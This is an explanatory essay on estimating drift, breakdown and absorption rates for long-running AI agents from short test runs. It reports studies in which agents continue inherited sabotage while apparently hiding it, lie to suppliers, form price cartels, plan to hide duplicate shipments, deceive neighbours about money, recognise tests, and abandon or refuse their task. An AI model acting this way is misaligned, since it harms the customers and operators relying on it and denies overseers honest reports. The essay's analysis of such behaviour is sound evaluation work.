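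As in the refusal chains, each step multiplies the gap between the two starts by the second eigenvalue, λ. If the gap is still large after ten steps, the chain may be mixing slowly and the gap will eventually close, or λ may equal 1 and the gap will never close. In the second case, the two starts lie in separate basins. A basin is a set of starting states from which runs end up in the same attractor.

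Ten steps are too few to tell these cases apart, as four invented agents show.

| Entry rate | Exit rate | Chance that ten drifted runs all stay drifted for ten steps | Drifted at step 1,000 after a clean start | Drifted at step 1,000 after a drifted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 37% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 99% | 61% | 94% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

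The clean runs wouldn't help much either. With an entry rate of 0.1 percent, ten clean runs of 30 steps have a 74 percent chance of all staying on task. A tester could easily see no entries and no exits for any of these agents, although the first will be drifted 9 percent of the time in the long run and the last will stay in whichever state it started in.

Menon and colleagues report that most models varied considerably between runs after taking over the same record. If some of a model's runs recover fully, that model can leave the drifted state, but its exit rate may not be constant. The first few choices after the takeover could decide whether a run recovers, because each further wrong purchase would give the agent another example to copy. The timing of recoveries would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the exit rate is constant, the same fraction of the remaining drifted runs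 recovers at every step, whereas recoveries stop early if the first choices decide the outcome. Seeing the difference would take runs much longer than ten steps.

The pressured takeovers also all began from a single GPT-4o-mini run. The ten seeds changed the available stocks and the messages that followed, but not the record, so the results describe recovery from only one drifted state. The agent inherits a text full of wrong decisions and a portfolio of wrong stocks, and it keeps receiving praise from the simulation for as long as it drifts. Each of these could slow recovery. Giving an agent the drifted text with a clean portfolio, or the reverse, would show which part slows recovery most.

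### Was the prompt ambiguous?

An agent that keeps the old stocks might have misunderstood its instructions. It was originally instructed to use its whole quarterly budget for the goal, which does not clearly require selling stocks it already owns. The good results from clean starts do not rule this out, because those agents had no wrong stocks to sell.

Menon and colleagues therefore compared two prompts in the pressured takeover test. Only one said that the budget covered "previous investments that can be sold if no longer optimal". GPT-5-mini adhered to the goal consistently with that sentence but struggled to without it, so its drift under the weaker prompt was probably a misunderstanding. The other models drifted about as much or slightly less with the clearer prompt, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drifted marginally more.

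Ambiguity cannot explain most of the remaining drift, since the researchers used the clearer prompt in their main experiments. In one goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its sole objective and called two clean-energy stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". In the pressured takeover, the same model even invested new money in pursuit of the wrong goal. Listing every required sale in the prompt might fix the first failure, but the second would probably need a different remedy.

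*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (September 2026) also found that recent models resist a single burst of pressure. It examines sustained pressure on agents whose instructions don't specify the goal, so unclear instructions remain a concern even for models that follow a clear prompt well.

### Emergency-room triage

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments with five seeds in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told the agent to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while news alerts, complaints and deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. Drift here means departing from the system prompt's instruction, which many people would consider unethical, so a high drift score does not mean that the agent became more harmful.

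The score is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. Over 45 steps from a clean start, most newer models resisted the pressure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did not. But after taking over a drifted record from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. In the goal-switching takeover, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning did not fully recover.

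Some models therefore seem to enter the drifted state more easily in the queue task than the trading agents did, and most leave it faster. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and that the models may also have preferred one goal to the other. The environment may make the drifted state easier to leave too, because a badly placed patient eventually leaves the queue, but a stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. An exit rate measured in one job does not apply to another.

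### Newer models and other people's records

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar contrast for newer Claude models working as AI research agents. None of the four models sabotaged the research from a clean start. When the institute had them take over a record in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its output, which suggests it was concealing what it did.

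UK AISI calls such tests less direct evidence than tests with a clean start, because a model may never meet the seeded situation in real use. But it also points out that one model may inherit another's record when several work in the same research environment. This also happens when an operator switches models partway through a job.

Seeded starts have a further weakness if the model can tell that it did not write the record. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' past answers and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of insertions that contradicted its preferences, and never disowned text it had written. It disowned 88 percent of records showing serious misbehaviour, but that test did not include misbehaviour the model had really produced for comparison. Sometimes the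 only clue was a hidden formatting tag.

If a model recovers from a drifted record because it recognises another agent's work, a test seeded with that record overestimates how easily the model would recover from its own mistakes. The trading results do not consistently show that models recover more easily from another agent's record. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning followed GPT-4o-mini's drifted record but readily changed course in the goal-reversal test, where the record was its own. However, that record was not a mistake when the model wrote it, so the two tests differ in more than who wrote the record.

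*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied a real Claude coding session of 9,643 agent steps at 12 points, gave the copies to 23 models, and asked questions such as which programming language the model preferred. A judge model scored how closely each answer kept to the reserved manner of a standard assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. For 17 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the copied session than after meaningless text of the same length. This change in manner and expressed preferences does not imply that the models would abandon an assigned goal.

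In 57 real sessions, the change was already present at the first measured point and did not grow afterwards. Automatic summaries of the context did not remove it, and the gap changed by an average of only 0.03 points over 169 summaries. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Newer models are therefore not consistently more resistant to an inherited record. The absolute sizes of the gaps are less certain, because in the study of 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed about whether the average gap was even positive.

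### Notes for a successor

The earlier restart example assumed that a bad state can pass to the next run through notes. Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each of 3,680 sessions, an agent played "Worker C", one of four workers on a team, and summarised a technical document. For half the agents, the manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement, then surveyed the agents' political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

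In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, repeated rejection made all three models more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, while pay and the manager's tone had no large effect. The shift was about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest standardised effect, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 0.6 standard deviations, which is medium to large. A small shift in points can be this large in standard deviations because different sessions of the same model give very similar answers.

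In a follow-up with 320 sessions, agents wrote two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves. New agents then read these notes and worked under the easy conditions. Even under those conditions, agents given a note from a repeatedly rejected agent also expressed less faith in the system on average. The notes mostly described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so a filter for political statements would miss most of what they passed on.

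The experiment measured survey answers, not how well or honestly the agents worked, and some of the agents' writing showed that they suspected they were being studied. A shift in average attitudes also does not give the probability that a bad state survives a restart. The experiment covered only one handover. If each note passed on half of the shift, little would remain after five handovers, but if successors wrote equally strong notes of their own, the shift would persist through any number of restarts. Repeating the handover ten or twenty times, as in the telephone-game experiments, would show which happens.

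## Agents left running for days or weeks

The trading experiments lasted a few dozen steps. Some researchers have let agents run for thousands of steps, managing simulated businesses or living in a simulated town. Such runs are slow and expensive, so the researchers have usually repeated each one only five or six times. Five or six runs are enough to discover states in which agents get stuck, but too few to estimate reliably how often agents enter those states or how long they stay in them.

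### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders products by email, sets prices, and directs a second agent that does the physical work, such as restocking. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, or five to ten hours of real time, and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model did the task five times, and one human did it once.

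| Operator | Average final net worth | Worst run | Share of simulated days after the last sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 18% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 20% |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final net worth was 2.6 times the human's, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 15 to 95 percent. o3-mini succeeded in four of five runs, which gives an interval of 28 to 99 percent, so five runs per model are too few to tell which is more reliable.

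Most failures began when an agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often strayed from the task instead. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue and had not resumed work when the run ended almost 700 messages later. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent wrote that it would use its tools but did not call them for the last 1,300 or so messages.

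Backlund and Petersson write that agents rarely recovered from such failures, but they describe one that did. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. Around message 1,081, it inferred from the date on an old email that its products had arrived, then restocked the machine and made some sales. A test that stopped at message 1,000 would have recorded a permanent failure. The o3-mini run might also have recovered after message 2,000, so we cannot tell from these tests whether the failures are an absorbing state or one with an exit rate of about 1 in 1,000.

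The share of a run that an agent spends in a failed state also depends on how one measures time. The o3-mini agent failed to call its tools in about 65 percent of its messages. But the simulated clock advances only when an agent uses a tool, so those messages took up almost no simulated time, and the last column of the table understates this kind of failure. Net worth also obscures it, because an agent that stops working early scores higher than one that keeps trading badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst result, $476, is the starting money minus twelve daily fees, with no purchases or sales.

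A full context window does not explain most of the failures. Of the nine models compared, seven stopped selling after their 30,000-token memory had filled up, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopping an average of 51 simulated days later. Across models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did not sell more when the daily fee was removed, and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

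### Newer models

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now go out of business or try to cheat the agent, and customers may demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515 (±$1,074) over five runs. If the margin is the standard deviation between runs, the final balances were fairly similar. If it is the standard error of the average, the standard deviation between runs is about $2,400. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

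According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of getting worse. The breakdowns of 2025 therefore seem much rarer in these models. But even if none of a model's five runs broke down, the probability of a breakdown could be as high as 45 percent per run at 95 percent confidence. Good results also do not carry over to every retail task. *AutoVend* (2026) found that four of five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program in a simulation where they managed a network of vending machines and paid for each restocking visit.

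Other kinds of misconduct have also appeared in the tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs of each model and four games in which the three competed at the same location. All three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the price up. Grok 4.7 also wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, which could make the behaviour persist.

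An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four, although it considered collusion about thirty times. If the two models were equally likely to collude in a game, the chance of this split would be 1 in 210. The difference is probably real, though it may depend partly on the rivals each model faced. But four games without a cartel are compatible with a true rate of up to 53 percent per game, and the thirty or so refusals can't be treated as independent trials because they occurred within those same four games.

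Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* gives a similar count for another business simulation, in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs (95 percent interval, 43 to 95 percent). This figure is a share of runs, not an occupancy.

Some models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, a Chinese news report published by 新智元 in November 2026, described how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper during its run. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and finished twelfth. An agent in a real shop might be suspicious much less often.

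### Five towns of ten agents

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left groups of ten agents running in a simulated town for 15 days. The town has more than 40 locations, follows New York time, and receives real weather and news. Agents have more than 120 tools and separate memories for past events, diary entries and relationships with other agents. They can pass laws, transfer money and vote to remove one another. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero, and it must earn money to pay for recharging.

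The researchers created five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all ten agents in one world, and the fifth world used a mix of the four models. The table's figures for survival and confirmed deceptions come from the paper, and its offence totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account of the study.

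| World | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grok agents fought from the first day, and all were dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no offences but failed to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. The Claude agents passed many laws, with 98 percent of votes in favour. They committed no violence, theft or arson, but had the most confirmed deceptions. Most often, an agent asked its neighbours for a donation and told them it had no money left, when the town's records showed that it still had some.

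The total number of offences depends heavily on how long a population survives. The Gemini world had nearly four times as many as the Grok world, but over 15 days instead of four. The rate was about 4.6 offences per agent per day in the Gemini world and at least that high in the Grok world, where some agents died before the end.

The counts do not all agree. The paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 offences in the mixed world, while the company's account gives 352. The paper also lists 28 acts of arson by an agent named Flora, but elsewhere gives a total of 56 for the same agent. Its figure for another agent, Kade, apparently includes an act of intimidation, which the paper's definition of an offence excludes.

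The design also encouraged some of this behaviour. The prompt told agents that they could restore their influence through "social dominance", including by punching and intimidating others, though it also warned that violence was criminal. It told the agent acting as conflict mediator to create conflict, if necessary through physical confrontation. The offence rates were therefore measured in a town that rewards aggression, and may be much higher than they would be in an ordinary workplace.

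The researchers work for Emergence AI, which sells agent systems and concludes its account by arguing that future autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures. This commercial interest does not invalidate the results, and others can check the counts because the company has released its prompts and logs.

### How much one run per world can establish

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and published one representative run of each. They write that the numbers varied between repetitions but each world's general outcome was consistent. They do not report the number of repetitions, so a reader cannot tell how precisely they estimated the chance of each outcome.

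If a world collapses with probability p, then n independent runs all collapse with probability p^n. When all n do collapse, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for p excludes only values that would make this happen less than 2.5 percent of the time, so its lower end is 0.025^(1/n).

| Number of runs, all ending in collapse | 95% interval for the probability of collapse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
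| 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

Judging from the published run alone, collapse could be anything from rare to certain for ten Grok agents. The repeated runs strengthen the comparison between models. If the model made no difference, the chance of three collapses in three Grok runs and none in three Claude runs would be 1 in 20. With four runs of each, it would be 1 in 70. So if "several" means at least four, luck is unlikely to explain the difference between Grok and Claude.

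Ten agents in one town do not count as ten independent repetitions either, because agents retaliate against each other. In one chain in the logs, a punch was followed by another punch, then a threat and a theft. One early quarrel can raise the offence counts of half the agents, so the number of independent observations is closer to the number of towns than to the number of agents.

The paper also describes the outcomes as a small number of distinct attractors. In the two-model conversations described earlier, researchers could look for an attractor by checking whether many runs ended in the same way. The five worlds published here have five different labels, so they do not show outcomes clustering. They also all had the same starting conditions, and evidence for an attractor would require runs of one model from different starts. The labels are uncertain too. The paper defines a world as collapsed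 if fewer than half of its agents are still operating before the end. The GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds meet this definition, but the researchers labelled them "Dysfunction" and "Complexity".

### Could the first week have predicted the rest?

Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had diverged within the first week, and suggest that early data could therefore predict later outcomes. In support of this, both populations that collapsed had died out by then or did soon after. But forecasting what each world will look like on day 15 is harder than seeing that two worlds differ on day seven.

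The paper's daily counts allow a rough test. A language model produced them by labelling every action, and they include false alarms, failed attempts and diary entries about earlier offences. After seven calendar dates, the count was 249 in the Gemini world and 127 in the mixed world. At that average pace, the totals would have been about 605 and 308 by the seventeenth and last date in the logs, but they were actually 1,018 and 600.

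The Claude world is a clearer case. Its count of flags stayed at zero for the first nine dates and then rose to 29. The researchers checked them, confirmed 18 as deceptions about money, and classified the other 11 as part of experiments openly declared in the town. A forecast based on the first week would have predicted none of the flags. All 29 came from only about six episodes, so it is hard to tell whether the agents had become more deceptive or a rare event happened to occur late.

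A proper test would train a forecasting rule on the first weeks of some runs and check it against the final weeks of others. The published data contain too few runs for this, though the unpublished repetitions might be enough for a first attempt.

### The same models in mixed company

In the mixed world, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Akkil and colleagues compare each model's offences per 100 actions in that world with its rate in the world where all the agents ran on that model.

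| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0.0 | 0.04 |

The researchers conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the population around it. Their best evidence is Grok, which committed ten offences in 2,277 actions in the mixed world. At the rate in its own world, it would have committed about 105. Having fewer aggressive neighbours to retaliate against could explain a drop of this size.

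Roles could explain some of the difference in Grok's behaviour between the two worlds, however. Grok played all ten roles in its own world but only three in the mixed one, and those three may be more peaceful. Agents run by the same model also varied widely. In the mixed world, Gemini ran both Flora, whose offence rate was 7.8 percent, and Anchor, whose rate was 0.6 percent. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both worlds and run each world several times.

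The evidence that Claude became worse is much weaker. All three of its offences came from Kade, the agent in the role of risk researcher. Kade committed none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. If Kade's offence rate had been the same in both, the chance of all three falling in the mixed world would be about 33 percent. All three also came from a single dispute on day 10, when Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home. Retaliation is a plausible explanation, but one dispute is too little evidence to estimate how often Claude agents retaliate.

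In the mixed world, the number of offences rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain one another. But Emergence AI writes that the levelling off came when seven of the ten agents died. Three agents will usually commit fewer offences than ten, even if their behaviour hasn't changed.

### When there is no stationary distribution

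These towns show why a stationary distribution may not exist or may be useless. The agents' memories accumulate, and the outside news never repeats. The agents added 32 articles to the constitution in the Claude world, 15 in the mixed world and 12 in the Gemini world, and each new rule could change their later behavior. Deaths are permanent, although buildings reopen after a fire. The town's law allowed agents to create new members, but none of the five populations managed to do so.

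If the dead are never replaced and every agent always has some minimum chance of dying, the population will eventually die out, so the stationary distribution describes only an empty town. This applies even to the Claude world, where nobody died in 150 agent-days. If deaths are independent and equally likely every day, that record is compatible with a death rate of up to 2 percent per agent per day. At 1 percent, half the agents would be dead after 69 days.

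A forecast may still be possible when memory keeps growing. The exact state never recurs, but the rates of moving between coarse labels may stay steady, and an investigator can check this by comparing early and late parts of a run. Akkil and colleagues describe the total number of punches, thefts and arson attacks in the Gemini world as rising almost in a straight line over 15 days. A constant offence rate would be a reasonable description of that period, even though the world's memories and laws kept changing.

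Even if the rates change, occupancy over a fixed horizon is still well defined. Suppose an agent gets stuck with probability 0.1 percent per step. Its chance of recovering is 1 percent per step for the first 1,000 steps, then falls to 0.1 percent because wrong notes have piled up in its memory. Starting from normal, the agent is stuck for an average of 8 percent of the first 1,000 steps and 32 percent of the next 1,000, or 20 percent of the whole run. A tester could estimate the 20 percent by averaging over enough independent runs of 2,000 steps, but runs of 1,000 steps would give about 8 percent.

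The estimate holds only for runs of the tested length under similar conditions. All five towns received the same weather and news, which makes the comparison between models fairer but also means the published runs cover only one short period of outside events. An operator who expects conditions to vary needs test runs under different conditions.

For irreversible events, an operator may care more about the time until absorption, such as the number of days until an agent goes bankrupt, deletes essential data or needs a permanent shutdown. The Grok population lasted about four days and the GPT-5-mini population less than seven. The Claude and Gemini populations outlasted the experiment, so their survival times are known only to exceed 15 days. An average that left them out would understate survival time. The next section gives the formulas for absorption times in chains with several states.

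### Behaviour among survivors

An operator may also want to know how the agents that are still running behave. A quasi-stationary distribution describes this mathematically. It gives the share of runs in each state, among those not yet absorbed, when these shares stay the same from step to step.

Take the earlier invented agent with an entry rate of 1 percent and an exit rate of 4 percent, and suppose that 0.1 percent of working agents and 2 percent of stuck agents also shut down permanently at each step. If a share q of the running agents is stuck now, the share among those still running one step later is

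[0.01(1 − q) + 0.94q] / [1 − 0.001(1 − q) − 0.02q].

The numerator is the number of agents that are stuck after the step, and the denominator is the number still running. The share stays the same from one step to the next when q is 15.1 percent. Without shutdowns, it would be 20 percent.

Stuck agents shut down faster, so fewer of them remain to be observed. At these shares, about 78 percent of shutdowns happen to stuck agents. An operator who studied only the agents still running would therefore underestimate both how often agents get stuck and how much harm getting stuck does.

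With more states, an investigator removes the absorbing states from the table of transition probabilities and finds the largest eigenvalue of what remains. Once the share of surviving runs in each state has settled, this eigenvalue is the chance that a run lasts one more step. The matching left eigenvector, scaled to add up to one, gives those shares. For a finite chain, this method works from every starting state if the remaining states can all reach one another and the chain is not periodic among them. In the example, the eigenvalue is 0.9961, so a running agent lasts another 258 steps on average.

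A quasi-stationary distribution is useful only if the starting state stops affecting the survivors' distribution well before most of the population has been absorbed. In the example, the influence of the starting state falls to about 1 percent within 70 steps, which is soon enough. In a population that dies within four days, it may not fade in time. The method also assumes constant transition rates, so it can account for death but not for growing memory or changing transition laws. In those cases, reporting the occupancy up to a fixed horizon, together with the share of runs that ended early, requires fewer assumptions.

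### Agents in real businesses

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, launched in December 2026, agents start and run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, and could create other agents to help them. All 15 businesses lost money.

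| Model | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 | $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 | $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 | $311 | 1 |

Results varied widely within each model. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, but its worst business lost almost twice as much as Gemini's best. As in the first vending simulation, the score favours inactivity, because an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. The losses are also weak evidence of how these agents would perform over a year, because 77 hours is very little time for a new business to find customers.

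Unintended actions in this test could be counted against a known total running time of 1,155 hours, from fifteen businesses running for 77 hours each. If a certain unintended action never happened in that time, its rate would be below about one per 386 hours with 95 percent confidence, assuming a constant rate across all the businesses. An agent running for 30 days could still take that action almost twice on average.

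Other field reports are harder to turn into rates. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI and related companies. To calculate how often something goes wrong, a reader would also need the hours or messages logged at each machine and a complete count of incidents. Company staff could help with orders and restocking if an agent asked, so the results reflect both the agents and the staff.

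Customers can change the outcome too. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters bankrupted an AI-run vending machine by persuading it to give away all its stock. It also reports on a San Francisco shop that an AI agent runs at a loss. These cases show that such failures can happen outside a simulation. But the reporters set out to manipulate the machine, so we can't infer from its bankruptcy how long it would have lasted with ordinary customers.

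## Predicting long runs from short recorded traces

Running an agent for a simulated year costs far more than running it for 20 steps. A cheaper approach is to record many short runs, estimate the transition probabilities from them, and calculate how the agent would behave over a longer run. TraceToChain, published in April 2026, is a fixed procedure for doing this, with built-in checks. It passed its tests on artificial data, but the paper leaves the full test on recorded runs of real agents for later work.

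### From recorded events to a chain

A trace records one run, event by event. TraceToChain describes each event by a list of features, such as whether the agent called a tool or received an error. It then clusters events with similar features, and each cluster becomes a state. The clusters in its examples include planning, calling a tool, retrying and waiting. Two absorbing states, success and failure, end the run.

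Next, it counts how often each state follows each other state and adds a small constant α to every count. Without this step, called Laplace smoothing, any move absent from the traces would have a probability of zero. If the chain has m states besides success and failure, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(c_ij + α) / (c_i + α(m + 2)),

where c_ij is the number of recorded moves from i to j and c_i is the number of recorded steps that began in i. Suppose an agent with two such states was stuck for 20 recorded steps and never went straight from there to success. With α = 1, the estimated chance of doing so is 1/24, or 4.2 percent per step, even if such a move is impossible. Smoothing hardly affects common states but can dominate the estimates for rare ones. TraceToChain therefore gives a range for each probability. For one agent design, the chance that a retry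 led directly to success was 3.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 9.2 percent.

The chain must then pass two checks. The first compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. The second-order chain fits the recorded data more closely but needs many more parameters, 150 instead of 30 when there are five non-absorbing states. The first-order chain passes only if it scores better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes each parameter. The second check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of predicted and observed finishing times for successful runs. If either check fails, the developers advise against using the forecast until someone finds better states.

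The checks catch different faults. When the developers generated 15 datasets from a chain with second-order memory, the finishing-time test rejected none of them, but the AIC check rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict finishing times well without capturing all of the agent's memory.

### The chance of success and the length of a run

Once the probabilities are known, the forecast is a short piece of matrix algebra. Let Q be the table of transition probabilities between the states that do not end the run. The entry of Q^t in row i and column j is the probability that a run that began in state i is in state j after t steps. Adding these entries over all t gives the expected number of steps spent in each state before the run ends:

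N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix. If every run eventually ends, the powers of Q shrink to zero, so multiplying the sum by I − Q leaves only I. Therefore N = (I − Q)^−1, which is called the fundamental matrix.

A new invented agent has these probabilities for its next step:

| Current state | Working | Stuck | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 90% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
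| Stuck | 5% | 93% | 0% | 2% |

The rows of I − Q are (0.10, −0.04) and (−0.05, 0.07). The determinant is 0.10 × 0.07 − 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the rows of the inverse are (14, 8) and (10, 20). A run that starts in the working state therefore spends on average 14 steps working and 8 stuck, or 22 steps in all. Each working step has a 5 percent chance of success, so the run succeeds with probability 14 × 0.05, or 70 percent. A run that starts stuck lasts 30 steps on average and succeeds half the time.

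The chance of success within d steps from a given state is that state's entry in (I − Q^d)Nr, where r lists each state's chance of succeeding on the next step. Starting from the working state, the chance is 33 percent within 10 steps, 48 percent within 20, 63 percent within 50 and 69 percent within 100.

Suppose a tester stops every run after ten steps. By then, 33 percent have succeeded, 9 percent have failed and 58 percent are still going. Of the finished runs, 79 percent succeeded, but this is too high as a forecast because about a third of the unfinished runs are stuck. A chain fitted to enough of these ten-step traces would give the correct forecast of 70 percent, provided the two labels determine the next step.

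The chain also shows which repair would help more. Cutting the chance of getting stuck from 4 to 3 percent per step would raise eventual success to 72.9 percent, while increasing the chance of recovery from 5 to 6 percent would raise it only to 71.4 percent. TraceToChain's developers suggest using such calculations to choose which changes are worth a new test.

### Seven artificial datasets

The developers tested the whole procedure on seven datasets, each imitating the traces of an existing agent framework. A known absorbing chain generated 400 traces for each framework, with random noise in the features. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of these traces and predicted the share of the other half that had succeeded by each step up to step 50. The largest gap between the predicted and observed shares in any dataset was 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the seven datasets' largest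 gaps was 4.8 points.

Chance alone could produce errors of this size. If the true share is 40 percent, the observed share in 200 traces has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. All seven chains passed the finishing-time test, but with at most 200 successful traces, the test could detect only gaps of roughly 10 points or more.

The traces came from a Markov chain, so the experiment could show that the procedure recovers such a chain, but not that real agents behave like one. The fitted and held-out traces also came from the same process and covered the same range of lengths, so the forecasts were for new runs but not for longer ones. The developers write that the public failure records they imitated lack the necessary detail about each step. Trajectories from SWE-bench and τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools while talking to a customer, would first need stable feature definitions.

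### Absorbing chains from a real model

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, fitted an absorbing chain to 357 traces of Claude Sonnet, which averaged eight steps each. The traces came from 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. The chain's states were five risk levels, from safe to violated. The level depended on the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. The absorbing state was a violation, such as sending credentials to an outside address.

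Predictions of the next level from the current one alone were correct 75.3 percent of the time. Adding the previous level raised accuracy to 81.6 percent, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6 percent. A statistical test firmly rejected the first-order Markov property, under which the next level depends only on the current one. But a warning system built on the second-order chain caught the same share of violations, with the same share of false alarms, as one built on the first-order chain.

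A bigger problem is that the chain has no state for finishing safely. Dhodapkar and Pishori say every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from their choice of states, because a chain that can only end in a violation will eventually reach one. In the experiment, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. With a second absorbing state for those runs, the same calculation would give a useful probability of violation.

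Pooling different tasks in one chain also distorted the forecast. In the pooled chain, an agent at the mild level had a 46 percent chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30 percent at the critical level. The mild level looked more dangerous because it occurred mostly in research and communication tasks, and all the communication runs ended in a violation. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5 percent at every level.

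The researchers therefore fitted a separate chain to each of the four task types. Their warning system then caught 94.7 percent of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8 percent of safe runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full dataset (97 percent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). These rates are about the same as the warning system's, so most of its accuracy may come from knowing the task type.

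### When differences between tasks look like change over time

The simplest absorbing chain has a single working state with a constant chance of failure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed this model for agents, measuring a task's length by how long a human takes to do it. The model predicts that an agent that succeeds on 50 percent of tasks of one length will succeed on 80 percent of tasks about a third as long.

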